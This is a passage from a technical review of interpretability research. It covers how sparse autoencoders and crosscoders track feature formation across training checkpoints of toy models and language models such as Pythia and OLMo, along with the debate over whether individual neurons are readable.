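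*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows theoretically when recovery fails even with the correct directions. It analyses an autoencoder without biases or a sparsity penalty, trained on activations h = Wx from a toy model with polygon geometry. The best solution has the transpose of W as its encoder, so f = ReLU(WᵀWx). This is the toy model's output without the bias, so the autoencoder makes the same errors as the toy model when several features are active together.

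In their first example, feature 1 has its own dimension and features 2 and 3 form an antipodal pair. The true values (0.5, 1.0, 0.8) come back as (0.5, 0.2, 0), so feature 2, the strongest, looks weaker than feature 1, the weakest. Cui and colleagues call this *feature shrinking*. In the second example, three features form a triangle, and the values (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) come back as (0.3, 0, 0), so features 2 and 3 vanish.

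Recovery becomes exact as S approaches 1. At S = 0.9, when a feature in an antipodal pair is active, its partner is also active 10 percent of the time, and the feature's recovered value is then always too small.

The guarantee of exact recovery also requires that no two directions have a positive overlap. The square and the triangle satisfy this condition, but the pentagon doesn't. At most 2m directions in m dimensions can be free of positive overlaps, so the guarantee never covers more than two features per dimension. Cui and colleagues propose giving less weight in the loss to hidden dimensions that several features share, which improved recovery in their experiments.

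A crosscoder could sometimes do better than a single autoencoder here, because two features that cancel at one checkpoint may be separate at another. But if the geometry stays fixed after the features form, the extra checkpoints don't help.

### Crosscoders on data with known features

Jiralerspong and Bricken ran the most direct test of model diffing in which the answer is known. They generated 2,048 concepts as random unit vectors in 256 dimensions. Two simulated models shared most of these concepts, and 2.5 percent were exclusive to each model, for a total of 102. To imitate two different architectures, they applied a random linear map and shift to all of the second model's concept vectors. Some concepts occurred more often than others, and some tended to occur together. Each active concept had a value between 0 and 1, and the activations included a little noise.

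The crosscoders were trained on 800 million pairs of activations. A concept counted as recovered if a learned direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. Random directions in 256 dimensions would almost never match that closely, since 0.8 is more than 12 standard deviations above the average for random directions. A feature in a standard crosscoder counted as exclusive to one checkpoint if its relative decoder norm was above 0.8 or below 0.2.

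Averaged over five runs, the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder recovered a larger share of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared features. Its advantage was largest when the crosscoder had fewer features than there were concepts, which is probably the normal situation for a language model. It usually also had a higher rate of false positives, which were either shared concepts labelled as exclusive or features that matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this because they want to find dangerous differences between models, where missing a feature is worse than a false alarm. False positives are a bigger problem in a study of when features form, because each shared concept labelled as exclusive would look like a feature that had formed or disappeared between checkpoints.

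All three kinds of crosscoder learned the exclusive concepts later in their own training than the shared ones, though the delay was shorter with dedicated features. This fits the bias towards shared features and resembles the linear theory, in which weaker signals take longer to learn. If a crosscoder's training ends too soon, it will be missing the features that differ between checkpoints.

The test still covers only part of what happens in a toy model. Each concept is either fully present or absent, so none grows gradually, and the concepts' directions are random instead of forming polygons. Adding a concept also doesn't change how much room the others have.

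No published study seems to have trained a crosscoder on successive checkpoints of a toy model while the model learned its features. The closest experiment fine-tuned a toy model to change only how strongly two features were correlated. Although this introduced no new feature, a standard crosscoder produced a base-only feature and a very similar fine-tuned-only feature. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), which studies how networks lose old skills while learning new ones, analyses a simplified model with known features but uses crosscoders only for practical networks. It cautions against treating crosscoder features as ground truth.

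The missing experiment would take little compute. A researcher could save about 30 checkpoints of a toy model with n = 400 and m = 30, train a crosscoder on them, and compare its decoder norms with the true lengths |Wᵢ|. This would show how often the method reports a false birth and whether it dates real births correctly.

### The autoencoder's own sudden onset

Autoencoders are neural networks too, and their features can form abruptly even when the model under study isn't changing. Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, trained autoencoders with 2,048 features on layer 6 of a fixed, fully trained copy of Pythia-160M. For each feature, Yang measured its *purity*: the share of its 100 strongest tokens that had the same part of speech, such as noun or verb. Yang then checked how well the features' purity at each step predicted their purity at step 20,000, when training ended:

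| Training step of the autoencoder | Rank correlation with final purity |
|---|---|
| 46 | 0.03 |
| 178 | 0.06 |
| 261 | 0.16 |
| 464 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 0.41 |
| 2,154 | 0.49 |
| 10,000 | 0.88 |

For about the first 200 steps, a feature's purity did not predict its final state. The correlation between the two then rose quickly from around step 261, where a measure of clustering in the autoencoder's activations peaked. The tenth of features with the highest purity at step 1,000 (5 percent of the way through training) ended with an average purity of 0.82, compared with 0.47 for the lowest tenth. A random set of tokens would score 0.22, but the average of all active features, about 0.58 in one run, is a fairer comparison.

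Yang explains the onset with a model of clusters that all start at the same point. This collapsed state is stable until the clusters' variance falls below the largest variance of the data in any direction. It then becomes a saddle point, and small random differences decide which way each cluster moves. This is the same kind of escape as in the linear networks. Yang calls the result a feature lottery because a feature's early, partly random movement affects how interpretable it becomes.

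The outcome is still mostly undetermined at step 1,000, where the correlation is 0.41. Purity is also a narrow test of interpretability because it uses only 15 parts of speech, and it favours smaller autoencoders, whose broad features match these coarse categories more easily. But the early signal appeared in both types of autoencoder that Yang tested and at sizes from 256 to 8,192 features.

This onset happens over the autoencoder's training steps, while a plot of decoder norms runs over the language model's training steps. The onset therefore doesn't cause a false jump on that plot once the crosscoder has finished training. The risk is greater if a researcher trains an autoencoder on one checkpoint and keeps training it on the next. The autoencoder's training then advances along with the language model's, so a sudden improvement in the autoencoder could be mistaken for a sudden change in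 the model.

For an ordinary crosscoder, the random seed matters more for which features it finds. When Jiralerspong and Bricken trained the same Dedicated Feature Crosscoder three times on two language models, a broad feature for alignment with Chinese Communist Party positions appeared every time, but features for narrower political narratives appeared in only two of the three runs. A crosscoder may therefore miss features that exist in the model, so counting how many features form at each stage of training requires several runs with different random seeds.

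## Feature formation in language models set against the toy predictions

Researchers have tracked features through the training of real language models. The true features of these models are unknown, but the findings can still be compared with how toy models behave. In small toy models, features form in sudden jumps. Frequent features form before rare ones when there is no bottleneck, but a bottleneck can make them form together. The model often reaches a linear solution before its final one, and features sometimes change places after they form.

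### Four ways to follow features through training

Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on layer 6 of Pythia-160M and layer 16 of Pythia-6.9B. The largest crosscoder for the small model had 98,304 features, or 128 per dimension of the layer, and the one for the large model had 32,768, or 8 per dimension. Pythia models train for 143,000 steps, and 11 of the 32 checkpoints come from before step 1,000, the first 0.7 percent of training.

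*Crosscoding Through Time* covers three models with about a billion parameters each (Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM) and mainly compares three checkpoints at a time. The researchers chose checkpoints between which the model's accuracy on subject-verb agreement, or its middle-layer activations, changed a lot. For Pythia these were at about steps 64, 512, 2,000 and 143,000. For each feature, they estimated how much the model's preference for the correct verb would drop at each checkpoint if that feature were removed, then divided each estimate by the sum of the three. A feature with shares of 0, 0.01 and 0.99 affects the choice of verb almost only at the last checkpoint, although the network may have represented it earlier.

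Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, used separate sparse autoencoders instead of a crosscoder. They trained one on each of four layers at seven checkpoints (steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000) of both Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They treated features from neighbouring checkpoints as the same if their activations on a fixed sample of 20,000 tokens had a correlation of at least 0.5. They counted only features active on at least one token in 200, so the study can't show when rare features form.

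He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, studied the unembedding matrix, or *readout*, which turns a model's last hidden state into a score for every token. They fitted a crosscoder to this matrix at 32 checkpoints, for three Pythia models and OLMo-2-7B. The readout has one labelled row per token, so it is the closest thing in a language model to the toy model's W. It also covers rare tokens, which a text sample might miss.

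### Do features appear suddenly?

Ge and colleagues looked for evidence for the 2022 conjecture that smooth loss curves consist of many small jumps. They measured how long each feature took to reach peak strength after it first appeared. Some features formed gradually and others abruptly.

The evidence for gradual features is more secure than the evidence for sudden ones, because a norm that climbs over many checkpoints is harder to attribute to the method. After step 1,000, Pythia's public checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so a feature that takes 50 steps to form and one that takes 800 can both go from absent to present between neighbouring checkpoints. The sparsity penalty also levels off for strong contributions, so it pushes weak directions towards zero and leaves strong ones nearly unchanged, which would make a gradual rise look steeper. Some features that seem to appear suddenly are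 parts of one lasting feature that was split into several, such as the three features for repeated text.

The timing of the fall in loss also counts against a strong version of the conjecture. A network that gives every entry in Pythia-160M's vocabulary of about 50,000 the same probability has a loss of about 10.8 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms). Stecher and colleagues report that the model's loss was still above 5 at step 1,000 and ended near 2.9. So most of the fall had probably happened by step 1,000, about when most features began to form. Jumps by those features could explain only part of the remaining fall.

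He and colleagues sorted features by how their decoder norm changed over training. Very few had a sharp peak in the middle of training. This makes it unlikely that many features were short-lived, but it doesn't rule out sudden formation, because a feature that forms suddenly and then persists has no such peak.

They did find one period when several kinds of change coincided. They combined six measures, such as how much the decoder norms change and how far the directions rotate, into a single score. In all three Pythia models the score was highest between steps 512 and 1,600, and 20 of the 21 crosscoders they fitted to Pythia readouts gave the same window. To test whether the peak could be due to chance, they shifted the six measures in time independently of one another. The observed peak stood out clearly in Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B (p = 0.005), less clearly in Pythia-6.9B (p = 0.04), and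 not in OLMo-2-7B (p = 0.12). At most 2 percent of Pythia's readout features peaked in this window. Many had peaked between steps 16 and 128 and were fading by then.

Sudden changes in a model's behaviour can also come from the readout alone. In Pythia-6.9B, a linear probe on the last hidden state could tell singular subjects from plural ones almost perfectly by step 512, while the model still chose the right verb no better than chance. Judging by accuracy would therefore place the feature's formation too late. The toy model can't have this kind of gap because it uses W both to store a feature and to read it out.

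In a network with two separate matrices, a feature's representation and its readout can form at different times. To see what sets the readout's timing, He and colleagues trained three language models of 31 million parameters that differed only in the readout's learning rate, which was 0.25, 1 or 4 times the usual rate. The median readout feature peaked at step 128, 64 and 32 respectively, and the gap between probe and behaviour closed later in the slowest run. In the linear theory, a small mode grows at a rate proportional to the square root of the product of the two matrices' learning rates, so a readout that learns four times faster should also halve the waiting time. Checkpoints in this range were only at powers of two, so the experiment can distinguish halving from quartering but can't measure the scaling more finely. Each setting also had only one run. The three models' final losses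 were within 0.06 nats of each other, so the timing had little effect on the final loss.

### Attention sinks and a counting circuit

Whether sudden changes occur also depends on the model. Many attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, attend mostly to the first token whatever it is, a pattern called an *attention sink*. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) tracked these heads at ten checkpoints in each of three models, counting a head as a sink if it attended to the first token at least 30 times as strongly as to other positions.

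In OLMo 1B, the share of heads that were sinks rose from 7.4 percent after 117 billion tokens to 70.3 percent at the next checkpoint, after 264 billion. OLMoE 1B-7B is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. Xu lists its training text as the same collection used for OLMo. Its share of sinks rose from 3.5 percent at 20 billion tokens to 42.2 percent at 104 billion, 50.8 percent at 419 billion and 75.8 percent at the end. The share in Pythia 1B also rose gradually, to 57.8 percent.

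How different these curves look depends on the time axis. OLMo's jump lies somewhere in a gap of 70,000 training steps, about half the length of Pythia's whole run. Across that gap, OLMo's share rose by about 0.43 points per billion tokens, while OLMoE's rose by about 0.46 points per billion between 20 and 104 billion tokens. On Xu's logarithmic axis, OLMo's rise looks more than three times as steep as OLMoE's. OLMo's real jump could still be much sharper than the checkpoints show. The curves differ more clearly later on, because OLMo's share soon levelled off near 81 percent while OLMoE's kept rising slowly for trillions of tokens.

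The induction heads in the same models show more clearly what comes before a sudden change. In Pythia 1B, the strongest one attended to the right earlier token only about 4 times as strongly as to other positions at step 512, but 172 times as strongly at step 3,000. Xu found that its output had started to change long before that, with the number of directions it effectively spread over rising from 2.6 to 27 between steps 64 and 256. Similarly, the directions of a linear network's modes turn towards those of the data while the loss stays flat.

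The closest match to the toy theory comes from Chaudhari's *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, which trains a small transformer to predict line breaks in synthetic text with a fixed line width. The task requires counting characters. The network's performance changed suddenly when its representation of the character count formed a curve ordered from low counts to high. Removing the part of the hidden space that held the count had no effect early in training, but it raised the loss more and more as the curve took shape.

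Chaudhari also found two signs that the network was leaving a saddle point: the updates to the attention weights had low rank, and the loss briefly had a direction of negative curvature. Starting from smaller weights delayed the change, as the theory of linear networks predicts. This network learned one structure for one task, whereas many such changes would overlap in a full language model, so the same mechanism could operate there without a visible step in the loss.

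### Which features come first

In the crosscoders of Ge and colleagues, most features absent at the start began to form around step 1,000 and peaked at different times afterwards. The same step stood out in Pythia-6.9B, in two more Pythia-160M models with different random starting weights, and in a GPT-2 model. Training the crosscoder on different text made little difference.

This looks more like parallel learning than learning in order of frequency. In the toy model without a bottleneck, the number of learned features grows as t^(1/a), where a is the exponent of the frequency law. If a is about 1, the number grows in proportion to training time, so only 1.4 percent of the features learned by step 143,000 would have formed by step 2,000. If features really do start forming together near step 1,000, learning them strictly in order of frequency can't explain it.

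But the crosscoder itself could produce much of the shared starting point. It favours features that exist at many checkpoints, so when it runs short of features it will tend to leave out the late and rare ones, which would show whether features form in order of frequency. Features can also start growing together but be learned at different times, as in the toy model without a bottleneck, where the common ones finish growing sooner. A better test would compare each feature's activation frequency with the time it reaches, say, half its peak norm.

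Some evidence does link a feature's frequency to whether it survives training. Stecher and colleagues ranked the features of Pythia-160M at step 1,000 by how widely their activations were spread across the sample of text. Of the top quarter, 43 percent lasted until the end of training, compared with 0.6 percent of the bottom quarter. Part of that gap may come from how features were matched, since a narrow feature has fewer activations to correlate and is easier to lose track of. Guo and colleagues also found that wide toy networks represented features roughly in order of frequency, although they compared finished networks.

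Complex features also have a weak tendency to reach peak strength later. Ge and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 rate 100 randomly chosen features for complexity, from 1 (a single word) to 5 (a rich theme in varied contexts). The correlation between rating and the time of peak strength was 0.309, so complexity accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in timing.

The pattern is clearer for particular kinds of features in Pythia-6.9B. Features that respond to the preceding token formed between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which respond to a repeated token and help predict the token that followed it earlier, mostly formed between steps 10,000 and 100,000, as did features tied to a specific context. Induction heads rely on information about preceding tokens, so induction features may only be able to form after previous-token features. But induction features may also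 just be harder to learn, and the Pythia timings have no control like the one in Liu and colleagues' parity experiments.

The timing also depends on whether one measures attention heads or features. Induction heads pass Xu's test in Pythia 1B by step 3,000, well before most induction features appear in Pythia-6.9B. The models differ in size, and a head's attention pattern can form before a middle layer has distinct features that depend on it.

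Grammatical features develop in a similar progression. For a sentence like "The teachers near the desk are", Ge and colleagues found that features for plural nouns formed before features that recognize the phrase between the subject and the verb. Later, three features for that phrase each in turn contributed most to the correct verb. Removing a few dozen of the most important features was enough to disrupt the model's choice of verb.

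*Crosscoding Through Time* follows agreement over a longer period. In Pythia-1B, accuracy on a standard set of grammar tests rose from near chance to above 90 percent between about steps 64 and 2,000. Early in training, the features that affected the choice of verb included detectors for word endings such as "-ans" and "-ists". By the end, the important ones included detectors for prepositions and for nouns formed from verbs. In BLOOM, early features were often specific to one language. The number shared between languages grew most late in training, after accuracy had levelled off.

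This order may still fit the linear theory, even though a network there learns to tell animals from plants before it learns to tell a canary from a salmon. The theory predicts that stronger patterns are learned first, and a link between one word ending and the verb that follows can be strong and easy to learn. Frequency alone doesn't explain the order, since prepositions are much more common than words ending in "-ans". The measure also shows only when a feature begins to matter for agreement, so the network may have had a preposition feature long before using it for this task.

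### Word statistics before features

Ge and colleagues asked what a model learns during its first thousand steps, when the loss falls fastest but few new features form. They compared the model's predictions with the overall frequency of each token and the frequency of each token given the one before it. The predictions quickly came close to both, and the loss approached the lowest values possible from these statistics. They concluded that training has a *statistical learning phase* followed by a *feature learning phase*.

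The toy model with six features in three dimensions similarly passed through a linear solution before reaching its final one. Predicting from the previous token alone is also a simple solution, since the network can do it without moving information between positions. But the evidence for the two phases in Pythia is that their timing coincides. Nobody has shown that the early statistics must be in place before the later features can form.

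The early phase may also contain more features than a crosscoder at layer 6 can find. He and colleagues saw readout features peak in this period, between steps 16 and 128, and suggest that these features may reflect the stage when the model predicts from token frequencies. They also tested whether the readout rows of Pythia-160M separate 35 broad word categories, such as nouns for animals. By step 1,000, a probe could separate all 35. For 33 of them, accuracy improved most between steps 128 and 1,000, while the loss was still falling quickly.

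To measure how crowded the layer was, Ge and colleagues computed the feature dimensionality D from the crosscoder's decoder vectors at each checkpoint and summed it over all features. The total fell, then rose around step 1,000. They interpret the fall as features present from the start being compressed to make room for new ones. In Pythia-160M, the total eventually reached about 70 percent of the layer's 768 dimensions, or roughly 540. It stayed lower in Pythia-6.9B, which they attribute to the crosscoder having fewer features per dimension.

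The toy model suggests a different reading of the dip around step 1,000. Moving from a square to a pentagon adds a feature to the plane and lowers D for each one, but the total stays at 2, so more superposition alone doesn't lower the total. The total falls when the directions use the available dimensions unevenly. For example, two features with the same direction in a plane have D = 1/2 each, for a total of 1 instead of 2. The dip could therefore mean that the layer's feature directions briefly crowded into fewer dimensions. Other causes, such as a crosscoder that describes those checkpoints poorly, would look the same.

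### How long features last

Most features in the crosscoders of Ge and colleagues lasted for more than 60 percent of the checkpoints, counting a feature as present when its decoder norm was above 0.3. This percentage counts checkpoints rather than training steps, so a feature that forms at step 14,000 and never disappears exists for 90 percent of training but for only 12 of the 32 checkpoints, or 37.5 percent. One that forms at step 1,000 and never disappears exists for 66 percent of checkpoints. Most features therefore form early and almost never disappear.

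Their directions are less stable. For the features that formed during training, the direction before step 1,000 was nearly perpendicular to the direction afterwards. From then on, the directions turned slowly and stayed recognizably similar until the end of training. The early change is weaker evidence of instability than it seems, because these features barely existed before step 1,000. The direction of a very short decoder vector may be mostly noise, and two random directions in 768 dimensions are nearly perpendicular.

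In a related result, Stecher and colleagues found that what a feature responds to settled before its direction did. They selected about 50 features in each model that stayed matched in at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. At step 1,000, the inputs that activated these features were already close to those that activated them at the end of training, but the features' directions were almost unrelated to their final directions. In Pythia-160M, putting the step-1,000 directions into the final autoencoders raised the model's loss by 0.96 nats, about as much as deleting the features. But rotating the whole hidden space would produce the same results, and only comparing the angles between features could rule that out.

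The same 50 features seem to be unusually important. Deleting them all at once raised the loss of Pythia-160M by 0.90 nats, compared with 0.57 for a similar number of broad features that had not lasted. The error ranges overlap for that model, but the difference was clear in Pythia-410M (0.52 against 0.14). By step 1,000, 73 percent of the 50 features were present in the smaller model and 59 percent in the larger. However, the definition favours early features, because a feature first seen at step 80,000 can't appear in four of the six checkpoints.

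Some features exist before training. Ge and colleagues found features in the randomly initialized network that dropped suddenly and recovered around step 128, then slowly faded. They were especially common in the first two layers, and many responded to single tokens. This is plausible because random weights already give different tokens different activations. Stecher and colleagues report that about 35 percent of their lasting features in Pythia-160M, and 31 percent in Pythia-410M, were weakly active at step 0.

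Features in language models therefore seem to start in both of the ways seen in the toy models. Language models keep or lose structure already present in their random initial weights, like the networks of Guo and colleagues, and they also grow many features from almost nothing, like the linear networks.

Individual components can also change while the ability stays. Xu compared the heads that passed the induction test when the ability first appeared with those that passed at the end of training. The two groups overlapped by only about a third in each of the three models. In OLMoE, the two strongest early induction heads lost the pattern almost completely, while other heads took it up. Heads that became attention sinks, however, stayed sinks. The 2022 toy model had a simple version of such swaps, in which equal features exchanged positions without any lasting effect on the loss. Induction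 heads are not interchangeable in that way, and some of the early ones became heads that detect repeated tokens and still contributed to induction.

### The life cycle depends on the checkpoints

He and colleagues ran a test that affects how to interpret all these life cycles. In their main crosscoder for Pythia-1B, 24.1 percent of the readout features were strong early in training and then decayed. When they fitted another crosscoder, also with 32 checkpoints but starting at step 256 instead of step 0, only 0.02 percent of its features followed that pattern.

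The difference arises because the second crosscoder described the same weights differently, not simply because the missing early checkpoints hid the rise of these features. When the original crosscoder's curves were restricted to the steps from 256 onwards, 25.4 percent of its features still counted as early-decaying. In the second crosscoder, 91 percent of the features peaked at the first checkpoint and never fell below half their peak. Fitting the rows near initialization evidently leads the crosscoder to use features that then fade.

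Comparisons between models are less reliable when their checkpoints start at different times. OLMo-2-7B had few early-decaying features, but its first available checkpoint is at step 150, so its difference from Pythia-1B may come from the checkpoints rather than from how the models learn.

The crosscoder's settings change the picture as well. The table gives the percentage of readout features in each of the three main groups:

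| Model | Crosscoder features | Sparsity penalty | Early-decaying | Persistent | Late-emerging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 8,192 | 0.3 | about 46 | under 1 | about 53 |
| Pythia-160M | 8,192 | 1.8 | 7 | 83 | 10 |
| Pythia-1B | 8,192 | 0.3 | 41 | 22 | 37 |
| Pythia-1B | 24,576 | 0.3 | 24 | 64 | 11 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32,768 | 0.3 | 0 | 98 | 2 |

The Pythia-160M readout can therefore appear to have almost no lasting features or mostly lasting features, depending on the crosscoder's settings (the run with the stronger penalty also had an extra loss term to keep features in use). Crosscoders that differed only in random seed agreed to within about one percentage point, but this doesn't show that the shares describe the model, because they change with the settings. The window of rapid change between steps 512 and 1,600 was much more robust.

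How early the checkpoints begin seems to matter more than how closely they are spaced. When Ge and colleagues kept only every other checkpoint, the remaining 16, which still included many from before step 1,000, gave nearly the same results in less detail. They could not test the early phase in BLOOM or OLMo because the available checkpoints for those models start too late. *Crosscoding Through Time*, which uses three or four checkpoints per model, acknowledges that the choice of checkpoints can influence its conclusions.

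Uneven spacing between checkpoints can create an apparent trend. Stecher and colleagues report that the number of new features per training step fell about 40-fold early in training. Their first interval covers 1,000 steps and the next covers 9,000. Features that appear and vanish between two checkpoints go uncounted, so the longer interval can understate the rate. If the same number of features were new at the end of each interval, dividing by the number of steps would alone make the rate fall 9-fold. Some of the reported drop is probably real, but the 40-fold figure overstates it.

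### What if most neurons have one job?

The toy model is meant to explain why features are hard to read from a network's neurons, but in late 2026 several researchers questioned whether they are hard to read. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata revisited InceptionV1, the image model whose confusing neurons had helped to make the case for superposition. Cammarata argues that the cause was not superposition but flaws in the architecture, which overloaded the later layers, and weak tools, which made those layers look worse. When the architecture was updated with later improvements, with the same model size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata also estimates that about 90 percent of neurons in language models have one main job if positive and negative activations are counted separately. The essay presents all this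 as a working hypothesis.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) describe neurons as sparse, concisely describable and predictable. In one test on a mixture-of-experts model, for each token they kept only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons in the subnetworks the model had chosen, and the loss rose by 2.9 percent.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron adds to the output instead of what activates it. In about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in a Llama model adds the token "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, so its effect on the output is simple even though a list of the inputs that activate it would look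 incoherent.

A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9 percent. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, but the number needed per token grew about twentyfold. Each neuron might be readable, but any one prediction depends on more of them as the models get larger.

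These results weaken one argument for superposition, which is based on neurons that respond to unrelated things. They bear less on the toy model's main premise, that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. The toy model's hidden layer corresponds most closely to the *residual stream*, the vector that every layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. Neurons sit in separate layers, which are usually several times wider than that vector. If most neurons have distinct functions, a single layer writes more features than the residual stream has dimensions, so their directions must overlap there. A neuron that matters on only a small share of tokens is also sparse in the way the toy model's features are.

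The new results affect the toy models in which individual neurons matter, such as the networks where two unrelated features end up on one neuron by accident. If such sharing were common in language models, Shone and Dunlap would probably have found neurons with two unrelated effects more often, though they counted only cases where both effects occurred at once. Many of the jobs Cammarata describes group related things together. The word model of Prieto and colleagues also does this, placing "chemistry" near "biology", while the 2022 toy model pairs independent, unrelated features.

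Readable neurons would also make it easier to study how features form. A neuron keeps its place in the network throughout training, so an experimenter could follow it from checkpoint to checkpoint without fitting a crosscoder. But induction heads change during training, which suggests the experimenter should identify what each neuron does again at every checkpoint.
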